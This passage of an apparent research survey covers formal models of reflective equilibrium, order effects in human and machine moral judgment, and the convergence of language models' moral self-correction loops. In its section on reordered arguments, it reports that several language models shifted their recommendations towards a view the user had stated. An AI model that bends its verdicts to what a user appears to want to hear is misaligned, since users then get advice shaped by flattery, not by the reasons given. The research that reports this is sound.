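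This rise probably overstates how far the reasoners moved towards each other. A starting set that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with every other set, and full equilibria are always consistent, so a pair can become compatible just because each reasoner removed its own contradictions. Freivogel's similarity measure avoids this problem because it compares the two sets sentence by sentence. It counts a contradiction between them as twice as large a difference as a sentence on which only one reasoner has a view. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57, where 1 means identical.

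Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs of reasoners incompatible. According to Freivogel, this happens when only an unwieldy theory could cover both sets of commitments. Each reasoner then picks a simpler theory of its own, and the two theories conflict.

Rawls relaxed the demand for agreement differently. In an overlapping consensus, citizens keep their different moral doctrines and agree only on a political conception of justice. Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, simulates the ideal version, in which each citizen's own wide reflective equilibrium justifies accepting that conception. Rawls called this "full reflective equilibrium". It is a condition of a whole society and is different from the full equilibria that Freivogel counts.

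### Every possible starting point

In a second test, Freivogel ran the program from all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments for each of 30 random sets of arguments. In the median case, 870 starts led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different ones. In the example he illustrates, 1,143 starts led to 22 equilibria, half of which were each reached from 23 starts or fewer.

Part of this reduction follows from the definition, because a full equilibrium must be consistent and contain everything its theory implies, and most starting sets don't meet those conditions. With 22 end states, the 27% agreement between pairs looks less like chance, because two runs that each reached one of 22 equally likely equilibria at random would agree only about 5% of the time. Basins of unequal size would raise the chance rate, since two runs are more likely to both end in a large one.

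Although there were few equilibria, in all 30 sets of arguments every sentence appeared in some full equilibrium and its negation appeared in another. If one of the sentences had been "the daughter may tell her father his wife is out", some starting commitments would have led to accepting it and others to rejecting it.

Only 8 of 30,879 starting points had full equilibria that together included every sentence and its negation. This test is demanding, because it excludes starting points whose equilibria differ on only one sentence, even an important one.

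Freivogel repeated both tests with four other sets of weights:

| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | Starts with only one full equilibrium | Pairs that ended in the same one | Compatible pairs, start to end | Median number of full equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% to 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7% to 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5% to 31% | 32 |
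| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% to 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% to 23% | 55 |

The weights hardly affect how often a single starting point leads to only one full equilibrium, but they more than double the agreement between different starting points. Freivogel attributes this increase to systematicity. Few theories are both short and far-reaching, so reasoners who start with different commitments end up choosing among the same few.

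The last column supports him, since the number of equilibria falls as systematicity gains weight. But in the three rows where faithfulness is 0.10, agreement between pairs ranges only from 27% to 34% and does not rise steadily with systematicity. Agreement is lowest where faithfulness is highest, which suggests that reasoners also disagree because the score rewards them for staying close to where they began.

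Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium allows several justified end states without allowing everything. Whether having several discredits the method is a separate dispute. His results may understate the number of end states for realistic moral questions, which involve far more than seven sentences. He expects more sentences to produce more ties and more end states.

### Other versions of the same model

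Freivogel had searched for weights that often lead to full equilibria, so his results don't show what happens with weights chosen for other reasons. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tried 36 combinations of weights and four versions of the model, with six to nine sentences and their negations. This came to 576,000 setups (*Introduction*).

Two versions kept the squared penalties. Nobody had given a reason for squaring, so two others used penalties that grow in proportion to the mismatch. The versions also differed in how they searched. Two considered every possible theory or set of commitments at each adjustment, as in the original. The others could change the reasoner's attitude to only one sentence at a time, which is closer to how people revise their views and takes much less computation.

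In the versions that searched everything, 73% and 76% of the end states had the highest possible score. In the versions that changed one sentence at a time, only 45% and 33% did, because these runs can get stuck below that score, like the score-raising loop that forbade both the daughter's and the nurse's lies. A better search would not always produce a single answer, though, because Freivogel and Cacean found that several states tied for the highest score in 58% of setups.

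In their *Summary*, Freivogel and Cacean call the overall share of full equilibria among the end states "rather low", though it was considerably higher with some weights than with others. Freivogel's figure of 52% is therefore probably too high for a reasoner with arbitrary weights. None of the four versions was best on every measure.

A small change in how the judge weighs account against faithfulness can abruptly change whether the reasoner revises its first judgments. With proportional penalties, if account weighs more, the commitments in every highest-scoring state match the theory's content exactly, so the reasoner revises its first judgments wherever the theory requires it. If faithfulness weighs more, the reasoner in a highest-scoring state keeps every commitment it started with.

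With squared penalties, a heavy weight on systematicity produced many ties for the highest score. On average, 2 states tied when account and systematicity each had a weight of 0.1, and 27 tied when systematicity had a weight of 0.8. This is partly because the systematicity measure gives every single-principle theory the same score, regardless of how much the theory implies. In Freivogel's simulations, a high weight on systematicity reduced the number of equilibria across all starting points, but it can increase the number of equally good states open to one reasoner.

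Simulated runs can also take different routes to the same end state. With proportional penalties and one change at a time, runs from a single start split into about 21 routes on average under some weights, but nearly all of these routes led to one end state. So if two runs diverge after the second round, an experimenter can't conclude that they will reach different end states.

Freivogel and Cacean warn against extending their results to larger sentence pools. In the versions that change one sentence at a time, the share of end states with the highest possible score fell as the pool grew from six to nine sentences. A published reconstruction of one philosopher's article on the trolley problem needs 25 sentences. With that many, a program that considers every set of commitments would have to compare about 850 billion sets at each adjustment.

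### Reasoners that meet one case at a time

People rarely have all the relevant cases in front of them at once. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter model a reasoner who sorts cases one by one into "accept" and "reject". Each case is a set of yes-or-no answers to a list of questions. Each rule has a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of answers in which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the rule.

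Suppose each case is a lie, described by four yes-or-no questions: whether the listener will soon forget what they are told, whether the lie spares distress, whether the speaker is family, and whether the listener once asked to be spared bad news. The case of the father with dementia is then YYYN. If this is the central case and the tolerance is 0.25, the rule permits any lie that differs from it in at most one of the four answers.

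Some cases come with an intuition about whether to accept or reject them. If a case has no intuition, or the intuition agrees with the rule, the reasoner sorts the case by the rule. Otherwise it must resolve the conflict. Suppose the next case is NYYY, a father with a good memory who once asked his daughter to keep bad news from him. Intuition permits the lie, but the rule forbids it because two answers differ from those of the central case. The reasoner can change the central case or the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case.

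Its choice can affect later cases. Suppose that a nurse's case follows, YYNY, with a forgetful patient who also asked to be spared, and that the reasoner has no intuition about it:

| Response to the first conflict | Rule afterwards | Verdict on the nurse's lie |
|---|---|---|
| Change the central case's answer about memory | NYYN, tolerance 0.25 | Forbidden |
| Change the central case's answer about the earlier request | YYYY, tolerance 0.25 | Permitted |
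| Raise the tolerance | YYYN, tolerance 0.50 | Permitted |
| Suppress the intuition | YYYN, tolerance 0.25 | Forbidden |
| Postpone the case | YYYN, tolerance 0.25 | Forbidden |

The reasoner never reopens a verdict and cannot change its rule in a way that would overturn one. If a postponed case comes back, its intuition is gone, and the reasoner decides the case by applying the rule. Every run therefore ends with a rule that fits all the verdicts.

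This restriction also makes the order of cases matter. If the nurse's case comes first, the original rule forbids her lie. When the case of the father with a good memory comes next, the reasoner can no longer raise its tolerance or change the central case to YYYY, because either change would permit the nurse's lie.

Each case in the simulations had five features, which gives 32 possible cases and 128 non-trivial rules. Two reasoners who each picked one of these rules at random would agree less than 1% of the time. Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran groups of ten reasoners that did not communicate and counted how many different equilibria each group reached. Some reasoners mostly changed the central case, some mostly changed the tolerance, and some picked one of the four responses at random.

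Ten reasoners who started from different rules and had little else in common reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Sharing a starting rule reduced that number more than anything else did. Averaged over the other conditions, the fewest equilibria reached from different starting rules was still more than the most reached from a shared one.

Groups that started with the same rule still split further as the share of cases with intuitions grew, because each conflict between intuition and rule gave the reasoners another chance to choose differently. Intuitions did make some individuals more coherent. Reasoners with a tolerance above 0.5 can accept two cases that have no answer in common, but they did so less often when they had more intuitions.

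Reasoners that mostly changed their tolerance reached fewer equilibria than those that mostly changed the central case. This is partly because a reasoner that changes nothing but its tolerance can end with one of only four non-trivial rules. The strategy can also fail. When a reasoner with a strict rule met several cases it was inclined to reject, it sometimes lowered its tolerance until it accepted nothing.

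Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tested whether groups would agree more if their intuitions followed a pattern, with a case being intuitively acceptable only if it had a particular feature. This increased agreement when few cases came with intuitions, but made no noticeable difference once more than a tenth of them did.

Groups came closest to agreement when their members shared a starting rule, a way of resolving conflicts, a ranking of which features to change first, a proportion of intuitions and an order of cases. Under these conditions, reasoners that mostly used one strategy, either changing the central case or changing the tolerance, often reached only a few equilibria or a single one. Even when reasoners saw the cases in the same order, occasional differences in their choices were enough to make them diverge, and shuffling the order separately for each reasoner made them diverge further.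 A shared starting rule increased agreement more than a shared order did, but even with both, the final rules usually did not overlap substantially.

### Why the two models disagree

The two approaches differ most in what a reasoner can undo. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, every sentence is available from the start and every commitment stays open to revision, so the reasoner can replace a badly chosen theory in the next round. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, an early verdict limits every later change of rule. Random choices therefore have lasting effects in the second model, whereas in the first, chance plays a role only when options tie.

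The studies also measure agreement differently, so their results don't contradict each other. In their main results, Baumgaertner and Lassiter compare ten reasoners at once and count two as agreeing only if they end with the same rule and the same verdicts. Freivogel's figure of 27% is for pairs, so it would fall if he required ten reasoners to agree.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose their simplifications so that each reasoner would easily reach an equilibrium. They argue that if agreement fails even in these favourable conditions, we shouldn't expect it in less ideal ones. The argument works for simplifications that also help reasoners agree, but the ban on reopening verdicts may make agreement harder. It guarantees that each reasoner settles, but also stops two reasoners from correcting the early choices that separated them. Baumgaertner and Lassiter acknowledge a trade-off of this kind.

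Freivogel and Cacean's one-sentence-at-a-time versions lie between the two models, since they search narrowly but can reverse earlier decisions. With squared penalties, they reached more end states per start than the full search for most weights, typically four to six instead of two or three. With proportional penalties, they often reached only one. Narrow search can therefore increase path dependence, but how much depends on how the judge scores mismatches. Nobody has tested how much disagreement would remain in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model if verdicts could be reopened.

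Neither approach includes language or learning. The sentences and cases are fixed in advance, so a reasoner that starts with the truth and the white lie can't come up with "let him talk about her". It also can't invent an argument or reword a principle to escape a contradiction, though a language model may do both in a single critique. And it doesn't get better at judging with practice. We therefore can't use the counts to predict how many end states a language model has.

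The reasoners in these studies don't interact either. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that the reasoners would agree much sooner if they could share their rules and verdicts, as judges do when they follow one another's precedents. Freivogel is less sure, and asks whether interaction would lead to consensus or polarisation.

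## How the order of cases and critiques changes the verdict

Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated reasoners drifted further apart when each met the cases in a different order. An AI system that revises its own judgments may show a similar order effect, depending on whether the critiques it receives commute. Two critiques, A and B, commute if applying A and then B gives the same state as applying B and then A:

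F(F(s, A, J), B, J) = F(F(s, B, J), A, J).

Suppose the model has advised the daughter to let her father talk about his wife. One critique adds that the nurses should do the same, and another adds that the daughter should choose a quiet moment. The final answer includes both pieces of advice whichever critique comes first. The order does matter for the charges of cruelty and dishonesty, because each makes the model replace the answer that the other led to. The last charge therefore determines whether the model recommends the truth or the white lie.

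If every pair of critiques commutes (gives the same result in either order) from every starting answer, the order of a longer list can't matter either, because repeatedly swapping neighbours can turn any order into any other. Testing pairs is far less work, since the 16 principles in Constitutional AI form only 120 pairs but 43,680 sequences of four different principles. Each pair has to be tested from many starting answers, though, because two critiques may commute from one answer and not from another. If the model samples its words, the experimenter also has to compare the probabilities of the final answers instead of single results.

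### Earlier decisions that bind later ones

The order of critiques can change the verdict because the system treats its earlier decisions as settled. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002 working paper; 2004 journal article) describes an agent that considers linked propositions one at a time. The agent has an initial disposition on each proposition, the verdict it would give if it considered that proposition alone. It follows this disposition unless the propositions it has already accepted imply an answer, in which case it accepts that answer. List calls this the priority-to-the-past rule.

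Suppose a model is initially disposed to accept all of the following:

- Principle: it is wrong to make animals suffer severely for the sake of taste.
- Conditional: if that is wrong, then eating factory-farmed meat is wrong.
- Verdict: eating factory-farmed meat is permissible.

Any two of these are consistent, but the three together are not. Under List's rule, the model overturns whichever comes last:

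| Decided earlier, in either order | Decided last | What the model ends up accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Principle and conditional | Verdict | Eating factory-farmed meat is wrong |
| Principle and verdict | Conditional | The principle is right but doesn't rule out eating factory-farmed meat |
| Conditional and verdict | Principle | Making animals suffer severely for the sake of taste is not wrong |

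The six possible orders lead to three end states, all of them consistent, even though the initial dispositions and the rules of logic are the same in every run. Someone who saw only one run might admire the model for following a principle to an uncomfortable conclusion, or for refusing to let a principle override common practice, when the order of the questions determined which of these it did.

List's own example for a single agent concerns compulsory national service. A person is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their lives after school, and that national service would reduce youth crime. He also believes that such freedom would make national service unjustifiable and that reducing crime would justify it. He ends up against national service if he considers freedom first, and in favour if he considers crime first. Both arguments are valid, and he was inclined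 to accept the premises of both.

List proved that one order leads to accepting a proposition and another to accepting its negation if and only if the initial dispositions include some propositions that imply it and others that imply its negation. Changing the order therefore never leads an agent with consistent dispositions to contradictory verdicts, but it can still change the verdict if the agent has no initial view on some propositions. Suppose a model accepts that the daughter may lie if the lie spares her father distress, and that it does spare him distress, but has no initial view on whether she may lie. If the model considers that question last, it accepts that she may lie because its earlier answers imply it. If it considers the question first, it leaves it open and never returns to it, because List's procedure considers each proposition only once.

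For a single agent, then, order effects of this kind result from inconsistency, and removing the inconsistency removes them. But the theorem doesn't determine which of the three propositions about meat the model should give up. List also mentions a priority-to-the-present rule, under which the agent keeps its disposition on the newest proposition and revises earlier decisions to fit. Order would still matter under that rule. If the verdict on meat came last, the model would keep it and have to drop either the principle or the conditional.

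Changing the wording may have a similar effect to changing the order. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, apply the path-dependence model to framing effects, in which two descriptions of the same choice produce different answers. They propose that different descriptions can lead an agent to consider the same background propositions in different orders. Two critiques that make the same objection in different words might likewise lead an AI through different chains of reasoning.

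### Critiques that dictate a value

Critiques can also fail to commute when each one sets the judgment to a specific value. Let *x* again be the model's confidence that the daughter may tell the white lie. If one critique moves *x* to 0.8 and another moves it to 0.3, the final value depends only on which critique comes last.

Partial moves have a milder version of the same problem. With the halfway moves to 0.6 and 0.2 in the earlier example, the later critique has twice the weight of the earlier one.

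Critiques do commute if each multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The odds are x/(1 − x), so even odds correspond to a confidence of 0.5. Moving from there to 0.8 multiplies the odds by 4, and moving from there to 0.3 multiplies them by 3/7. Applying both factors gives odds of 12/7 in either order, which is a confidence of 0.63:

| Order of critiques | If each dictates a value | If each multiplies the odds |
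|---|---|---|
| For the lie, then against | 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.3 | 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.63 |
| Against the lie, then for | 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.8 | 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.63 |

Philosophers have debated this contrast in connection with Jeffrey conditioning, Richard Jeffrey's rule for learning from uncertain evidence. Suppose the daughter half remembers that her father once asked to be spared bad news. Call this request E, and let H be the claim that she may tell him the lie. If some experience changes her probability for E to q, Jeffrey's rule gives

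new P(H) = P(H | E) · q + P(H | not E) · (1 − q).

Say that H has probability 0.9 if he made the request and 0.3 if he didn't. An old letter raises her probability for the request to 0.8, and so H to 0.78. Her brother then tells her that she must have misremembered, which lowers her probability for the request to 0.3 and H to 0.48. If she talks to her brother first and is left at 0.3 for the request, and the letter then raises that to 0.8, H ends at 0.78.

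Frank Döring objected in 1999 that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect a rational person's final beliefs. Marc Lange replied in 2000 that the two sequences don't contain the same evidence. The daughter's brother has to divide her odds by more than nine to bring her from 0.8 to 0.3, but only by 2.3 to bring her from 0.5 to 0.3, so he must have been far more convincing in the first story. Carl Wagner showed in 2002 that Jeffrey's rule does commute if we define each piece of evidence by the factor by which it multiplies the odds. With the factors from the table, the request ends up with probability 0.63 and H with 0.68 in either order.

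So updates that don't commute need not be irrational, and whether a loop has an order effect depends partly on what counts as the same critique. A critique can set a value for the model's confidence, as when a judge reads the latest answer and states how confident the model should be. It can also supply a factor for adjusting that confidence, as when a judge states how strongly a new objection counts, whatever the model currently thinks.

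Factors have a disadvantage in a loop that runs for many rounds, because a repeated critique counts again each time. Applying "move to 0.8" twice has the same effect as applying it once, but multiplying even odds by 4 twice raises confidence to 0.94. If the loop applies the same two critiques ten times each, the model's confidence rises from 0.5 to more than 0.99, although the repeats add no new information. To prevent this, the loop has to record which critiques it has used. The Constitutional AI program kept no such record and could draw the same principle more than once.

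### Professional philosophers and the trolley problem

People show order effects too, even when they know the cases well. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented pairs of moral scenarios in varying order to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia. One pair came from the trolley dilemma, where someone diverts a runaway boxcar in one version (Switch) and pushes a man into its path in the other (Push). Other pairs concerned moral luck (a drunk driver hits a tree or a girl) and the difference between acting and failing to act (taking a drowning person's life vest or not offering one).

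When Switch came first, 54% of the philosophers rated Switch and Push as morally equivalent, compared with 73% when Push came first. The figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, and 53% and 68% for people outside academia. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, they were 50% and 75%.

The effect arises because opinions about Push are firmer than opinions about flipping the switch. People who have just condemned pushing the man tend to condemn flipping the switch as well, but people who have just approved of flipping the switch don't go on to approve of pushing. An earlier verdict therefore constrains a later one, as in List's model, but only when intuition about the later case is weak.

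Order also affected which principles the philosophers endorsed. At the end of the questionnaire, participants considered a version of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the experimenters also ordered the moral luck scenarios to influence endorsement in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Non-philosophers' endorsement did not depend on order in the predicted way.

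Schwitzgebel takes this as a sign that many philosophers chose a principle afterwards to justify verdicts that the order had already influenced. One reader of his post, Jeremy Pierce, asked how that differs from finding the principle that underlies our judgments about cases, which some philosophers consider the right method. The same question applies to reflective equilibrium, which involves adjusting principles to fit judgments. Schwitzgebel answered that people can arrive at a true principle through rationalisation. He was concerned that the principle changed with factors that the philosophers wouldn't accept as reasons.

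Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then looked for conditions that would make the effect smaller. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other scenario, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other scenario was either Push or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. The effect size in the last column is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

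| Scenario | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

On average, people rated Switch better than neutral when they saw it first and slightly worse than neutral when they saw it second. The share who rated Push and Switch as equivalent was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the shares were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first.

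Half the participants were told to reflect before answering, by considering arguments for and against their first reaction and how they would respond to variants of the case. They then had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. They took about twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the scenarios as equivalent (39%, compared with 54%). But their order effects were no smaller. The study was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a small reduction in the effect on ratings, either from philosophical training or from training combined with reflection.

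The order effect was also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, considered themselves experts on it, or said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the scenarios as equivalent rose from 26% in one order to 56% in the other, compared with 42% to 52% among other philosophers. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and there were only about a hundred specialists. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the findings on philosophers.

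The effect on principles did not reappear in 2015, when 59% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that this may be because the new questionnaire left out the moral luck scenarios and added others. The evidence that order changes verdicts on cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes the principles people accept.

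These experiments also did not test reflective equilibrium, because participants rated each scenario once and nobody asked them to compare their two ratings and revise the first. Another reader of Schwitzgebel's post proposed telling philosophers about the order effect and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought this might reduce the effect, but might also strengthen it by making people more anxious to seem consistent. He added that opinions that stabilise in this way could still be wrong.

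### Reordered arguments in language models

The largest test on language models covers single dilemmas with one argument on each side. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations with four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They used 200 dilemmas, half everyday problems and half situations an AI agent might face. In one, a user with a small budget asks whether to buy supplies for a charity event from a shop whose goods come from sweatshops.

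Each conversation gave the model a reason for the action and a reason against it, and ended with the question "So what do I do?" The program varied which reason came first and whether both came in one message or in two, with a reply from the model in between. In some conversations the user also stated a view at the start, or later raised a further consideration, relevant or irrelevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated each final answer on a scale from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Its ratings matched those of human raters exactly in 86% of a sample, while two human raters matched each other in 94%.

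Reversing the order of the two reasons switched the recommendation between "do it" and "don't" in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate. Splitting the reasons over two messages changed the recommendation in 10% to 24% of cases. Remarks about the weather did not change any model's average judgment.

When the reasons came in separate messages, all four models gave more weight, on average, to the later one. When both came in a single message, order had no statistically significant effect on the average judgment. The separate-message result is the opposite of what List's priority-to-the-past rule would produce. The models had already replied to the first reason before they received the second, but instead of keeping their earlier answer, they tended to move towards what the user had just said. This looks more like the partial moves above, in which the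 last critique counts most.

Some of the reversals counted in these percentages might have occurred without any change of order. Tennant and colleagues reduced random variation as far as they could, but they note that commercial models can still give different answers to identical prompts, and cost limited them to one random seed per model. The average shift is better evidence of an order effect than the percentage of reversals, because random variation wouldn't consistently favour the later reason. Reasonable people also disagree about the dilemmas used, and a model that is almost evenly balanced can reverse its recommendation after a very small shift.

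The models may take the later reason as a hint about what the user wants to hear, but this can't easily explain the whole effect. GPT-5.4 Pro and both Gemini models moved towards a view the user had stated outright, by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant movement towards the user's stated view, yet it still gave more weight to the later reason. Tennant and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that transformer models have trouble keeping track of the current state of a situation as a conversation proceeds.

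An operator can also impose an order without meaning to, by asking a model to reason in fixed steps. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models work through moral scenarios in four steps and used another model to identify the ethical theory behind each step. The leading theory changed from one step to the next more than half the time. In the three models they analysed most closely, utilitarian reasoning, which compares the consequences for everyone affected, was slightly ahead in the third step. In that step, the models were asked to evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have prompted them to weigh costs and benefits. The study did not rearrange the steps, so its results don't show whether a different order would have changed the final verdict.

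### Speaking order and position bias

A group of models can have an order effect even if none of its members does. Suppose three models agree that the daughter may tell the white lie if and only if it would spare her father distress and he would have consented to it. One model thinks both conditions hold, another thinks only the first does, and the third thinks only the second does. The group decides each question by majority vote and treats earlier decisions as binding.

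If the panel votes on the conditions first, it accepts each by two to one and must then permit the lie. If it votes on the lie first, it forbids the lie by two to one, accepts whichever condition it considers next, and must then reject the other condition, although a majority believes it is met. The verdict changes even though every member is consistent and none has changed its mind.

Lawyers call this pattern the doctrinal paradox, and List proved that changing the voting rule doesn't remove it if the rule treats all members equally and decides each proposition from their views on it. No such rule can guarantee a complete set of verdicts that never depends on order if members may hold any consistent combination of views. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore sometimes choose the verdict. Letting one member decide everything would solve the problem, but would leave little reason to have a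 panel.

Order can also matter in a debate because models see one another's answers. For example, one model might always permit the lie, another always forbid it, and a third agree with whichever model answered just before it. If the third model always answers last, the majority depends on which of the other two answers second. Further rounds in the same order don't change this. If all three answered at once, the third model's own view would decide the majority. Real models show something similar. Tennant and colleagues cite 2025 work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen as evidence of severe order effects when several models deliberate together.

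A language model that compares two answers may also favour the one in a particular position, such as the first, regardless of content. In a revision loop, this position bias can be mistaken for a property of the answers. Suppose a judge chooses the second of two equally good answers 70% of the time. A program that always puts the revision second will accept about seven out of ten pointless revisions, so the answer will never seem to settle. If the program puts the revision first, it will accept only about three out of ten, and the same answer will seem much closer to a fixed point.

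Putting the revision in a random position brings the acceptance rate to 50%. Neither answer then has an advantage on average, but many pointless changes are still accepted. A stricter program could run the comparison twice, with the positions reversed, and accept the revision only if it wins both times. If the two choices are independent, the rate falls to 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. Some good revisions would fail too. A revision that the judge prefers 90% of the time in second position and 60% in first would pass both comparisons only 54% of the time.

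Tennant and colleagues had their judge rate each answer separately, so position bias between answers can't explain the reversals they found. Such bias could matter in the second stage of Constitutional AI, where a model chose between pairs of responses.

### When an order effect is an error

Tennant and colleagues regard the order of reasons as morally irrelevant. They compare a model that changes its verdict when the reasons are reordered to one that gets 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3. The comparison is convincing if a verdict should depend only on the reasons available, because both orders leave the model with the same reasons. Schwitzgebel and Cushman likewise designed their experiments assuming that philosophers would not, on reflection, accept order as a legitimate influence, but they allow that some order effects may be rational.

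Some order effects are clearly justified, because acting on the first decision changes the facts for the second. If the daughter told her father this morning that his wife was out, telling him the truth this afternoon also reveals that she lied. A model that approved the lie first may therefore have good reason to continue it, while a model that considered the truth first would not have faced this problem. This reason disappears if the model has only discussed the lie and nobody has acted on it.

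Keeping to earlier decisions can also have value in itself. List finds the priority-to-the-past rule most plausible where the law requires respect for precedent, where reversals would be costly or damage credibility, or where the earlier propositions are more fundamental. A hospital that uses a model to draft guidance might want the model to follow last month's decision so that staff know what to expect. That need for predictability would justify an order effect between cases that came up at different times, but not between two critiques that a program drew at random a second apart.

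The hardest cases are those where an early critique changes what a later one objects to. An instruction to look for dishonesty produces no objection to "tell him the truth". But if a critique about cruelty has already turned that answer into the white lie, the same instruction produces a serious objection. Lange's reply to Döring applies here, since the instructions are the same in both orders but the objections are not. We should therefore expect the intermediate answers to differ.

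This doesn't mean the two runs should end with different answers. The truth that one run ends with can still be criticized as cruel, and the other's white lie as dishonest, but each run stops there because the loop no longer considers the earlier objection. A model that had to answer both objections at once could reach "let him talk about her" in either order. If an order effect disappears when the model reconsiders all the critiques together, forgetting caused it, and the loop's designer can prevent it by keeping the critiques in the state.

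If the effect remains after that, the two answers may be about equally good. The AI could then reasonably choose either, even by tossing a coin, but it would be wrong to recommend one with great confidence. A user who asks about the sweatshop goods and is firmly told to buy them would want to know that the AI might have advised against it just as firmly if the workers had been mentioned last.

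## What language models do when they revise their own judgments repeatedly

When researchers let language models revise their own output for five to fifty rounds, some loops settled, some alternated between two versions, and others kept drifting or growing. One loop can do several of these at once, because its score may settle while its wording, or even its verdicts, keep changing. Most of the models were small or are old by 2026 standards. None of the experiments below started runs on the same moral dilemma from opposing verdicts, so they are better evidence of whether self-revision settles than of how many end states it has.

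### Moral scores that level off

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked a model to correct itself in every round of a conversation, with its earlier answers still in view. One task used questions like the one about the grandfather and his grandson, to which the only unbiased answer is "unknown". In another task, the model completed sentences whose openings invited toxic language, and an automated tool scored the toxicity of the result. Both tasks used a version of Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

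On the bias questions, the score reached its best value in the first round and stayed there for the remaining four. Toxicity levelled off within about six of the ten rounds, on average. Scores also levelled off in four other tasks, including two in which GPT-4 worked with images. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-correction converges across tasks and models.

They attribute the difference in speed to free text being more complex, but the instructions also differed. On the bias questions, the model could keep its answer if it was very confident that the answer was unbiased. In the toxicity task, every round asked for another completion that was "less toxic than the last sentence". A model that followed this instruction exactly could never give the same completion twice. If its toxicity score is flat, either the model has stopped following the instruction or its changes no longer affect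 the score.

A flat score also doesn't show that individual verdicts have stopped changing. In the earlier example of a self-correcting model whose accuracy approaches 60%, once accuracy levels off, 12% of the answers still change from right to wrong in every round and another 12% change from wrong to right, so nearly a quarter of the verdicts change while the score stays the same. On the bias questions, a model could also switch from one stereotyped answer to another without affecting its accuracy. To tell whether the verdicts have settled, an experimenter has to compare each answer with the previous answer to the same question.

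Liu and colleagues also found that the model's uncertainty was still changing after the bias score had levelled off. On these questions, they calculated uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. Uncertainty took about ten rounds to level off, although accuracy had been flat since the first. The model was apparently becoming more confident in answers it had already given, which could make a later critique less likely to change them.

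### What might make the scores settle

Liu and colleagues propose that the repeated instruction activates a moral concept inside the model, meaning internal activity associated with unbiased or non-toxic text. They suggest that this lowers the model's uncertainty, so its answers vary less and the score stops changing.

To measure the concept, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones. The classifier's weights define a direction, and they measured how closely the model's hidden states (the numbers its layers compute while processing text) pointed in that direction. This signal also levelled off over the rounds. A second classifier used the change in the signal between two rounds of the same run to predict whether uncertainty had risen or fallen, and it was right 83% of the time.

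Liu and colleagues take this as support for a strong causal relationship. But the signal and the uncertainty both change over the rounds, so a classifier could do well just by detecting which of the two rounds came later, even if neither quantity affected the other. Changing the signal directly and checking whether the uncertainty changes too would test the mechanism better.

In another experiment, the researchers used the normal instruction in every round except 2, 5 and 8, when they asked for something much more toxic than the last completion. The internal signal turned sharply towards toxicity as soon as an immoral instruction arrived, even if all the earlier instructions had been moral. The activated concept was therefore reversible in the ordinary sense. Liu and colleagues call it irreversible, but they seem to mean that it stays moral as long as the instructions do.

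The result is easier to understand if the signal depends on the latest critique. The signal settles at one level under a constant moral instruction and at another under a constant immoral one. This resembles the critiques that set a model's confidence to 0.8 or 0.3 regardless of its previous value. A run stopped after round 7 would look much more moral than the same run stopped after round 8. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that a model resists immoral pressure after many rounds of moral self-correction. To test whether the moral state is an attractor, the researchers could have replaced one of the model's completions with a toxic one, kept the moral instruction, and checked whether the signal returned to its earlier level.

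### Whether the correction is superficial

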